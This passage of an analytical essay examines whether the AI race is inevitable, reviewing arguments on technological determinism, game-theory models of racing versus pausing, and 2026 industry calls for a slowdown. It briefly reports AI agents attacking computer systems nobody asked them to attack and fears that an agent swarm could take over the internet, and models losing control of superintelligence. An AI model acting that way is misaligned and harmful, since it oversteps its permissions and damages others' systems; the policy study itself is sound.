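Probability can make this more precise. Suppose somebody thinks that strong determinism and its rival are equally likely to be true. They then examine a technology that offered large gains and had no good substitute. Strong determinism gives restraint a probability of 0.05 in such a case, and the rival view gives it 0.30. They discover that people did hold back. The rule for updating is:

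new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on the rival view ÷ its probability under strong determinism)

A single case moves the odds from even to 6 to 1 in favour of the rival view, because 0.30 divided by 0.05 is 6.

If restraint had a probability of 0.9 under both views, the odds would stay at 1 to 1. Human cloning is probably close to this, because a determinist would also expect people to avoid something with such high risks and so little benefit. Nuclear power is more informative, but it had substitutes, so a determinist need not find Germany's decision very surprising. The most informative cases are probably the countries that could have built nuclear weapons and had dangerous neighbours. Anyone who thinks that military competition decides what states do should have expected more of these countries to build them.

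Two cases like the first would turn even odds into 36 to 1 if they were independent, but real cases often influence one another. The Fukushima accident, for example, affected both the German decision and the second Italian referendum. A more serious problem is that Maas and AI Impacts searched for examples of restraint, and anyone who searches the whole history of technology will find some, whichever view is right.

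To learn how common restraint is, a historian would have to choose technologies without knowing what became of them. Suppose the historian lists twenty tempting technologies this way and finds that people adopted eighteen and held back from two. Strong determinism implies about one case of restraint in twenty, and the rival view implies about six. The two cases of restraint multiply the odds in favour of the rival view by 36, but each of the eighteen adoptions multiplies them by 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. The final odds are nearly 7 to 1 in favour of strong determinism. A reader who heard only about the two cases of restraint would conclude the opposite.

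Nobody seems to have drawn up such a list, and it would be hard because people would disagree about which technologies were tempting. The known cases show that restraint is possible, including in military matters, but without a list they can't show how often it happens.

How much these cases reveal about AI also depends on how similar it is to the older technologies. Maas thinks people found restraint easier when a technology needed long development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions weaker or absent in AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ. For instance, if a policy worked for nuclear weapons because uranium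 is hard to obtain, anyone who wants to copy it for AI must first find something AI needs that is equally hard to obtain.

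## The argument that the AI race is inevitable

The fullest recent case for inevitability is the essay that Barnett and colleagues published in October 2025. They had founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds virtual environments for training AI and wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has five premises:

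1. Inventions come in a fixed order, each soon after the discoveries it depends on.
2. Societies with similar problems arrive at the same technologies, because there is often only one efficient solution.
3. Humanity cannot permanently forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no substitute.
4. AI is such a technology, because a machine could in principle do any task.
5. AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that only assists them.

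They conclude that full automation will come, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. They also think full automation would be good, but the argument does not depend on this.

The conclusion depends mainly on the last three premises. The first two support it less than they seem to. If inventions come in a fixed order, nobody could have built AI before computers, but it doesn't follow that anybody has to build AI at all.

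### Inventions that arrive together

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an unfinished invention, for almost the same device. Barnett and colleagues also cite the 1886 process for producing aluminium and the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each first ran in the spring of 1937. They quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who called multiple discovery "the dominant pattern" in science and thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed a special explanation.

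These cases are good evidence about timing. If Bell had given up in 1875, people would probably have got the telephone from Gray at about the same date. The cases also suggest that one inventor who holds back achieves very little. But nobody tried to get all the inventors to hold back, so the cases can't show what would have happened if they all had.

A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out inventions that were possible for centuries before anyone made them, such as the flying shuttle. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, gives another example, a geared machine for tracking the heavens that Greek craftsmen built in the second century BC. Nobody seems to have made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Merton counted some single discoveries as multiples because other researchers had dropped the same work when they heard that somebody had beaten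 them. He was probably right about many of them, but this way of counting makes it hard to find a counterexample to his view.

The essay's modern example is GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train such a model became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Drago replies that the model came so soon only because of decisions that could easily have gone the other way. Google published the design on which OpenAI's models are based instead of keeping it secret, and rich donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI when it was a non-profit. Drago thinks that such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can know that, and Merton would have expected some other group to find the same design within a few years, but in either case the dispute is about when the technology arrives.

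Multiple discovery is even weaker evidence of how a technology will be used. From 1893, a company in Budapest sent news, stock prices and opera down telephone lines to several thousand subscribers. Radio eventually took over that business, and most people everywhere used the telephone for conversation. The fact that two lawyers filed papers for the telephone on the same day is no evidence that conversation was its natural use, though a determinist could say it was and may be right.

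### Wheels without carts

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been out of contact with Europe for more than ten thousand years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, and infer that societies at a given stage must develop certain technologies and institutions, whatever their culture. They list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations developed independently.

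The wheel is an awkward example for them. People in Mesoamerica, the region that covers Mexico and part of Central America, put wheels on small figures that were probably toys, but according to Drago they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They did have good roads, including a Maya causeway that ran almost straight for more than sixty miles.

Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas of South America had llamas, which can pull carts, but used them only to carry loads. However, Inca roads often climbed mountains by steps, and the Aztec capital stood on an island in a lake, where a canoe could carry far more than a barrow. Carts may not have been worth building in these places, just as they may not have been where pack camels were cheap. These explanations don't cover the potter's wheel,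 which needs neither an animal nor a flat road. But Mesoamerican potters made excellent pots by hand and in moulds, so there was evidently more than one good way to make a pot.

The wheeled toys support the premise about invention, since Mesoamericans thought of the wheel without help from Europe or Asia, but they count against the idea that adoption follows invention. If carts would have been more efficient, whole civilisations passed up the better method for centuries. If carts would not have been more efficient, which is probably the case, then the efficient method depends on local conditions, and societies should converge only where their conditions are similar.

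A determinist's best reply is that the Spanish had conquered the Aztecs by 1521, with the help of smallpox and many thousands of local allies, and brought carts with them. A society can develop differently for a long time and then lose to one with better weapons and ships. This is Dafoe's argument from competition, though, and it doesn't depend on isolated societies having converged on anything.

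### Technologies with no substitute

Nuclear weapons are the essay's main evidence for the third premise, but Barnett and colleagues also cite other cases. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and its controls collapsed within about five years as the software spread over the internet.

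In each of these cases, a government tried to control something that other people were free to use. Britain, for example, did not want to give up its own machines. The failures show how hard it is for one state to contain a useful technology, but none of them tested a common rule. Some controls lasted much longer. China kept the secret of silk from Europe until about 550, when monks smuggled silkworm eggs to Constantinople, and the Ottoman Empire had no Muslim-run printing press until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Both cases fit the claim that people can only delay such technologies, although these delays lasted longer than most governments do.

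Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues narrow their thesis. They first claim that technologies in general appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. After discussing nuclear power and human cloning, they defend this claim only for technologies with decisive advantages. Drago adds that nothing could refute the narrower thesis, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up lacked a decisive advantage.

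Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence is usually reasonable. The second charge is more serious but only partly fair, because people can often judge a technology's advantage before they know whether anyone will adopt it. A determinist could make a testable prediction, for example that machines will do nine-tenths of today's paid work in at least one large economy by 2060. The essay contains nothing so definite, so Drago is right about the thesis as it stands.

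The third premise also assumes that people have to accept the lack of a substitute. Drago argues that they can create one through differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised it anyway, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply, and it now competes on price in much of the world. Drago says that renewable sources produce close to half of all electricity, and although the share was only about a third in 2025, the example is still a good one. If people can develop a substitute, many of them can give up a technology that nobody could do without before. The change was slow, however, because engineers made the first practical solar cell in 1954 and the world was still burning record amounts of coal seventy years later.

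Other critics have pointed out that the comparison with a stream ignores that people can coordinate through agreements and may get better at it. A defender of the essay could reply that large improvements in coordination have usually taken generations, and that AI may not leave that much time. That is a reasonable worry about speed, but the comparison with a stream doesn't support it.

### How quickly AI would pay off

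Barnett and colleagues say that a nation that declines to adopt AI will "quickly" fall far behind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving fast, but they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly and so will determine how quickly it has its effects. For instance, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years.

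They use "technological determinism" more narrowly than usual, to mean the view that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will overcome such obstacles. They think that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics hold this view.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, had already compared AI with electricity and the internet. The comparison with electricity favours their side. Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but American factories gained little from it until the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

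A speaker on a podcast by Epoch AI, a research group, disagrees, saying that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks have not appeared so far. Both sides may be right about different things. An office worker can start using a chatbot in a minute, but a hospital may need years to reorganise its wards around one.

If the gains come slowly, a country loses less by waiting two years, and the fourth premise is weaker. But countries can also compete to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues themselves ask whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing. A government that found a safe way to halve the length of its drug trials would put pressure on others to do the same.

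Even Erdil, one of the essay's three authors, does not expect full automation very soon. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil thought full automation was as likely to come after 2040 as before.

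These estimates vary a lot. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil said he had expected that fully automating remote work alone would take about another thirty years, and Besiroglu thought it would happen about a fifth sooner. Erdil and Barnett recorded an episode for Epoch AI about why their timelines for important milestones differed by a factor of two or three.

Both believers in accelerating progress and sceptics have made poor longer-range forecasts. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the American historian Henry Adams wrote in 1909 that the pace of progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a prominent sceptic of such ideas, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected use to settle at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

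None of this refutes the claim that full automation will come eventually, but it matters because a government can try things in fourteen years that it could not try in two. Erdil seems to accept something like this. Patel reports that Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development, which is different from thinking that a pause could never work. Patel also reports that both speakers agreed that civilisation needs a plan.

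### Tools that help workers and systems that replace them

The fifth premise relies on the essay's comparison between autonomous cleaning robots and a person with a better vacuum cleaner. If a cleaner with good tools can clean *a* rooms an hour, and having a robot clean one room equally well costs *r*, then an employer who cares only about money will pay the cleaner at most *a* × *r* an hour, leaving aside the cost of the tools.

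Suppose a cleaner does three rooms an hour and a robot costs £5 a room. The cleaner can earn at most £15 an hour. If the robot's cost falls to £2 a room, that limit drops to £6. If a new tool then lets the cleaner do six rooms an hour, it rises to £12. The limit therefore falls over time unless tools improve at least as fast as robots get cheaper. Barnett and colleagues have good reason to expect it to fall in the long run, since a person can move only so fast, while a robot may keep getting cheaper for decades.

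Chess offers some support for this. In 2005 two amateur players with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which people and machines could team up in any combination. For some years a good human partner made a chess program stronger, but the programs kept improving, and now a human who overrules one usually makes a mistake. Chess players kept their audience because people like to watch other people play, but few customers care whether a person prepared their invoice.

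Drago thinks AI that assists people can compete with fully autonomous systems. Far more individuals than companies might buy AI, so makers of tools for individuals would get more feedback and could improve their products faster. Drago also wants to act soon, because people who lose their jobs to automation will have less money to spend on tools that might have kept them in work. This is a plausible business plan, but the makers of fully autonomous systems are learning too, and Drago's argument that assistance is more useful today has weakened since 2025. Kapoor and colleagues report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check. When they tested leading AI agents on more open-ended work, however, expert reviewers rejected the research papers the agents produced.

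A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center points out that the personal computer and the internet came from a long tradition of building technology to extend human abilities. Both were enormously successful, but they never had to compete with machines that could replace the person at the keyboard, because no machine in the 1980s could do that.

Whether a tool assists workers or replaces them also depends on whether one looks at a task or a whole job. Spreadsheet programs took over the task of recalculating columns of figures. American firms then employed fewer bookkeeping clerks and more accountants, because easier calculation made financial analysis worth doing more often. The essay would answer that AI, unlike a spreadsheet, may eventually do the analysis as well, so past tools are a poor guide to its effects.

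Law can keep people in a job that machines might do more cheaply. In the 1950s a long-distance airliner often had a crew of five in the cockpit. New technology replaced the navigator, the radio operator and the flight engineer, but the rules still require two pilots. No airline can save money by flying with one pilot, so none loses business to a rival that does so. If governments made similar rules for doctors or judges, AI that helps them would not have to be cheaper than AI that replaces them, as long as the rules covered the competitors that mattered.

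The fifth premise is therefore plausible for work where customers care only about the result and no rule protects the worker. That may be most work, but the case for the essay's broader claim, about "virtually all human jobs", is weaker.

### If the destination were fixed

The blogger Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of soft determinism. Rice needs shared irrigation and farmers who agree on when to drain their fields, whereas a family can grow wheat alone. Ploughing rewards physical strength more than hoeing does, and Keller thinks societies that farmed with hoes became less patriarchal as a result.

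Keller also points out that a lot of water is not in the sea. Some is in mountain lakes, and some has been frozen for over a million years. Monarchy has been declining for centuries, but it is still a crime to insult the king of Thailand. The Amish, a religious community in North America, still do without much modern technology, though they are a limited example because they are protected by a national army that uses modern technology.

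Two routes to the same outcome can be very different. Keller thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, but the partition that accompanied India's independence in 1947 displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. An Indian official who said in 1946 that independence was inevitable would have been right, but knowing this would not have shown anyone how to prevent the killing.

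Delay also causes harm. Keller worries about children who would die waiting for medical advances, and expects opposition to self-driving cars to cause deaths. Anyone arguing for slowing AI therefore has to show that people would use the extra time for something worth the loss, such as better safety tests, and whether they would is a separate question from whether the AI race is inevitable.

The claim that full automation is desirable therefore needs its own argument. Death is inevitable, but few people see that as a reason to hasten it. If full automation would be a disaster, there would be reason to delay it as long as possible, even if it were unavoidable. Barnett and colleagues say that it would bring great abundance, cures that could extend billions of lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They say little in the essay about how people without jobs would get a share.

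Barnett had taken that problem seriously before. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within twenty years, and a two-in-three chance within a hundred. Mechanize has argued elsewhere that rich countries already redistribute income on a massive scale and would have far more of it to share. Drago and Keller both compare this future to countries that live on oil. A government that gets its money from oil instead of from workers has less reason to look after them, and many such governments have treated their people badly. The comparison is worrying but not conclusive, because a country that is already a stable democracy when the money arrives may do better, as Norway did.

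### How believing in a race can start one

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the testimony into themes and found that industry witnesses often presented AI as inevitable and that senators took up the idea. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. When the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned experts who wanted to pause AI development, he compared AI to a gold rush and said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

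Leach argues that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to see laws that would slow or meaningfully shape AI as impossible. This goes too far, because in September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to have a licence. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, but he had not given up on regulation. A study of transcripts also can't show whether the witnesses changed any senator's mind or merely said what senators already thought.

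Leach also notices that industry witnesses seemed to contradict themselves by saying both that nothing could stop AI and that anything but light regulation might stall it. The witnesses could answer that strict American rules would stall AI in America while other countries carried on. That answer is consistent, but it changes the subject from whether AI will arrive to which country will lead.

Fisher and Severini explain how believing that human-level AI is inevitable might help make it so. They trace the belief to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who argued in 1993 that superhuman AI would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to get it first. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to hurry. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was.

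Whether this can happen depends on the kind of problem the competitors face. In the version of the two mine owners' problem where buyers avoided coal dug by children, Firth did better by giving up child labour if he thought Holroyd was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose each owner thinks the other is 70 per cent likely to give it up, so both do. Then they read a pamphlet that convinces them child labour is inevitable, and each lowers his estimate to 60 per cent. Both now employ children, and the pamphlet turns out to be correct, although nothing about coal or mining has changed. In the original version, where employing children paid better whatever the other owner did, the pamphlet would have made no difference.

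Fisher and Severini do not measure how strong this effect is in AI. The effect has occurred in at least one famous case, when American scientists feared a German bomb programme that was far from succeeding. Telling people that a race is not inevitable has risks too. If a rival is racing, a government that believes otherwise may fall behind before it finds out.

Mechanize gains if people believe the essay, which ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks this explains a lot. Very few people can do advanced AI research, and a company that needs them would like them to think refusing makes no difference. But Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work for individual users, and would also gain if engineers thought otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues set out their view while announcing a new research organisation based on it. Patel, who hosted Erdil's debate,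 is an investor in Mechanize, according to *You Better Mechanize*.

An interest of this kind is a reason to check somebody's evidence, especially where nobody else can see it, but it does not make the claim false. The Yorkshire coal owners had money at stake in 1842. They were wrong about boys of eight but largely right that many pits could not yet manage without boys under thirteen. People found this out by looking at the seams and the boys' ages, and could not have worked it out from the owners' motives.

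Drago also argues that anyone who truly thought an outcome inevitable would feel no need to work for it, and mentions Marx, who predicted a revolution and campaigned for one. Marx had an answer to this in the preface to *Capital*, where he wrote that a society could not skip the stages of its development but could "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Barnett and colleagues can say the same about automation. But if a start-up's efforts can bring automation forward, governments and other companies can presumably delay it.

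## Whether AI rivals could agree to slow down

In 1842 every British coal owner was subject to the same Parliament, so one Act could bind them all. The companies that build the most advanced AI are mostly in the United States and China, and no legislature has power over both countries. The companies can slow down together only if they or their governments agree to, and if each side expects the other to keep its word.

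For about ten years, researchers have used game theory to study when AI rivals would want an agreement to slow down. The question became practical in September 2026 because the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly called for a slowdown.

### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the first well-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*, published in a journal in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI is safe, so if the winner chose 0.7, everyone faces a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

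Suppose two teams are racing, and the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *d*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *h* if its rival wins safely, where *h* measures its hostility to the rival. When the leader chooses care *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. The follower then gets about *s* − *d*, compared with *s*(1 − *h*) if it lets the leader win. It therefore overtakes whenever *s* exceeds *d*/*h*, so the leader cannot take more care than that and still win.

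If the lead is 0.2 and the teams are completely hostile (*h* = 1), the leader's care is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If *h* is 0.5, the chance falls to 60 per cent. The race is safer when the lead is longer or when a rival minds losing less.

In this example each team knows how far ahead or behind it is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, point out that knowing too much about a rival's progress made disaster more likely in the 2016 model, because it tempted teams to skimp on safety. This complicates the case for putting inspectors into AI companies. A company can more easily be careful if inspectors confirm that its rival is being careful too, but it might rush to catch up if they reveal that the rival is only a month ahead.

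When *h* is 1 in the model, a rival's safe victory is worth 0 to a team, the same as a disaster. A team that is about to lose therefore has no reason to avoid a disaster, but few governments would consider losing the race as bad as the end of civilisation.

### When a pause is stable

Roussel and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. Pausing means delaying long enough to make the system safe, and one of the states still builds superintelligence eventually. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system if it raced, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and no such risk if it paused.

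A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at *W* = 0 it does as well as the winner. If either state loses control, both lose *C*, which can be much larger than 1. The last important quantity is uncertainty, σ. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins, and a little extra speed is worth a lot.

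Take two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, one of the settings in the paper. If only one of them races, the paper's formulas give it an 82 per cent chance of winning. Suppose that losing control would be four times as bad as a safe win would be good, so *C* = 4. Racing against a rival that pauses is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4), or about 0.20. The full set of payoffs to one state is:

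| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| This state races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

A state does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. Firth and Holroyd were in the same position when their customers disliked coal dug by children. A mutual pause and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and each state should pause if it thinks the other is more than about 31 per cent likely to pause.

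With a lower *C*, the states need more confidence in each other. At *C* = 2 each must think the other at least 79 per cent likely to pause. Below about 1.6, both race whatever they expect, and above about 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. For equal rivals, a mutual pause is stable when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1

so a smaller winner's advantage makes agreement easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause becomes stable at a *C* of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ has about the same effect, because racing no longer gives a state such a good chance of winning.

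Unequal rivals find it harder to agree. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved alike. The leader is then willing to pause, but the follower will race while the leader pauses, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", unless *C* is above about 3.6.

The model shows that self-interest need not make states race. It does not show that the United States and China could agree now, because that depends on what their leaders believe about *C* and the risk of losing control. If racing gave the same 82 per cent chance of winning but only a 1 per cent chance of losing control, instead of 15 per cent, *C* would have to exceed about 38 before a mutual pause was stable. A leader who thinks the danger is mostly hype will therefore race even if he agrees that a catastrophe would be terrible.

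Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll and campaigns for a ban. Voters' opinions are also only indirect evidence of what a president or a general secretary thinks. Another weakness is that Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Somebody always wins in their model, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. The two kinds of uncertainty might affect a government's decision differently.

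### The calls for a slowdown

Earlier in 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By 12 September he had changed his mind, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

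Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

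He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to reveal much about how advanced AI goes wrong.

Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Anthropic's CEO within a day. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the proposal and thought that companies could hold back new capabilities from release, although research itself was unlikely to slow. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

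The day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not coordinate (cited by Devor in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*). If Altman meant it, OpenAI was like a state in the table above, willing to pause if its rivals would. Martin calls the situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma, but he describes companies that want some assurance before they slow down, which sounds more like a problem of trust. If so, believable promises might be enough without penalties.

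A slowdown is easy to endorse before it starts. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that regulation can change what companies find profitable, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Some northern coal owners likewise stood to gain from a law that would burden their rivals more than themselves. Such self-interest is a good reason for somebody else to write the rule, but not for rejecting a common rule altogether, since rules last longer when powerful firms can accept them.

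Companies would probably need government help in any case. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He outlined a five-part law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, so the industry's most prominent advocate of restraint wants a slower race rather than the mutual moratorium that Roussel and colleagues modelled.

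### How the governments responded

President Donald Trump refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." A Chinese government spokesperson also dismissed the proposal, calling it unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

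Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington later that month. Before the talks he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* called the summit "short on breakthroughs". The channel doesn't limit what either country may build, but it might build trust, since a government that hears about an accident directly is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

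On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing.

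The accord covers how carefully each company works and sets no limit on speed. At the signing, Trump explained why he wanted no limit: "You're probably not going to have a second place" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). In the model, this is a belief that *W* is close to 1, which makes agreement hardest.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He still expected competition for AI supremacy to continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military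 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

Three months after the September essay, the companies had promised more scrutiny and the two governments had agreed to talk, but nobody had agreed to slow down. This counts against the hope that expert warnings will quickly produce a common rule, though three months is short compared with the 58 years Parliament took to adopt Ashley's minimum age of thirteen.

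The American government had already shown that it could act fast. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

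This is good evidence that a deployment can be reversed. However, the order applied to one company for nineteen days while its competitors kept operating, so it was not a rule that bound them all. A company that withdraws a model from customers can also still keep it and learn from it. And an order to withdraw a model works only while the company controls it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, thousands of people may have copies that no order can recall.

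### If only one side slows down

Many people who would welcome a joint slowdown fear that if the careful side slows down alone, a careless one will win. This objection is strong when the two sides are evenly matched. In the numerical example above, the chance of losing control is 15 per cent if both states race. It only falls to about 12 per cent if one pauses alone, because the other will probably win and is still cutting corners. Pausing alone also lowers a state's chance of winning from 50 per cent to 18.

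A state that is well ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety without being overtaken. Amodei's plan relies on this. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop the theft of American models, so that a slowdown does not let China take the lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

These measures may make the third step of his plan harder. In the model, a longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower less willing, because a follower gains little from a pause that leaves it behind. China's complaint that the proposal was unfair fits this well. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to chips. Such limits may still be worth having if China will not agree to anything, but the United States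 cannot count on China agreeing to a pause while the American lead grows.

The objection also depends on the rival being less careful. That may be true, but the public statements of 2026 do not settle it. Xi repeatedly called for human control of AI, while Trump repeatedly opposed rules. Such statements are weak evidence, though, and China's government also wants AI in 90 per cent of its key industrial sectors by 2030.

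A leading state could try to make losing less frightening. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the model, success would mean a lower *W*. They see two main difficulties:

- An aggressive government would make the same promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. A penalty that looks large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made enormously powerful.
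- Governments change. A promise from one president may not bind the next, and power might also alter the ambitions of the people who hold it.

They think reassurance is more feasible if the rival is unsure that AI can bring such dominance or that the United States will achieve it first. This seems right, since an unsure rival needs less persuading. To dominate a nuclear power, a country would have to be confident of surviving its retaliation, and nobody knows whether AI could provide that confidence.

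### How AI differs from the coal mines

The coal case is most useful for AI inside a single country. Congress could bind every American AI developer, just as Parliament bound every British mine owner, but neither could bind competitors abroad. Distance protects AI developers from those competitors even less than it protected mine owners, because a Chinese company can sell the use of its model to a customer in Ohio as easily as to one in Shanghai. A government can ban foreign AI from its market, but that won't stop another country's army from using it.

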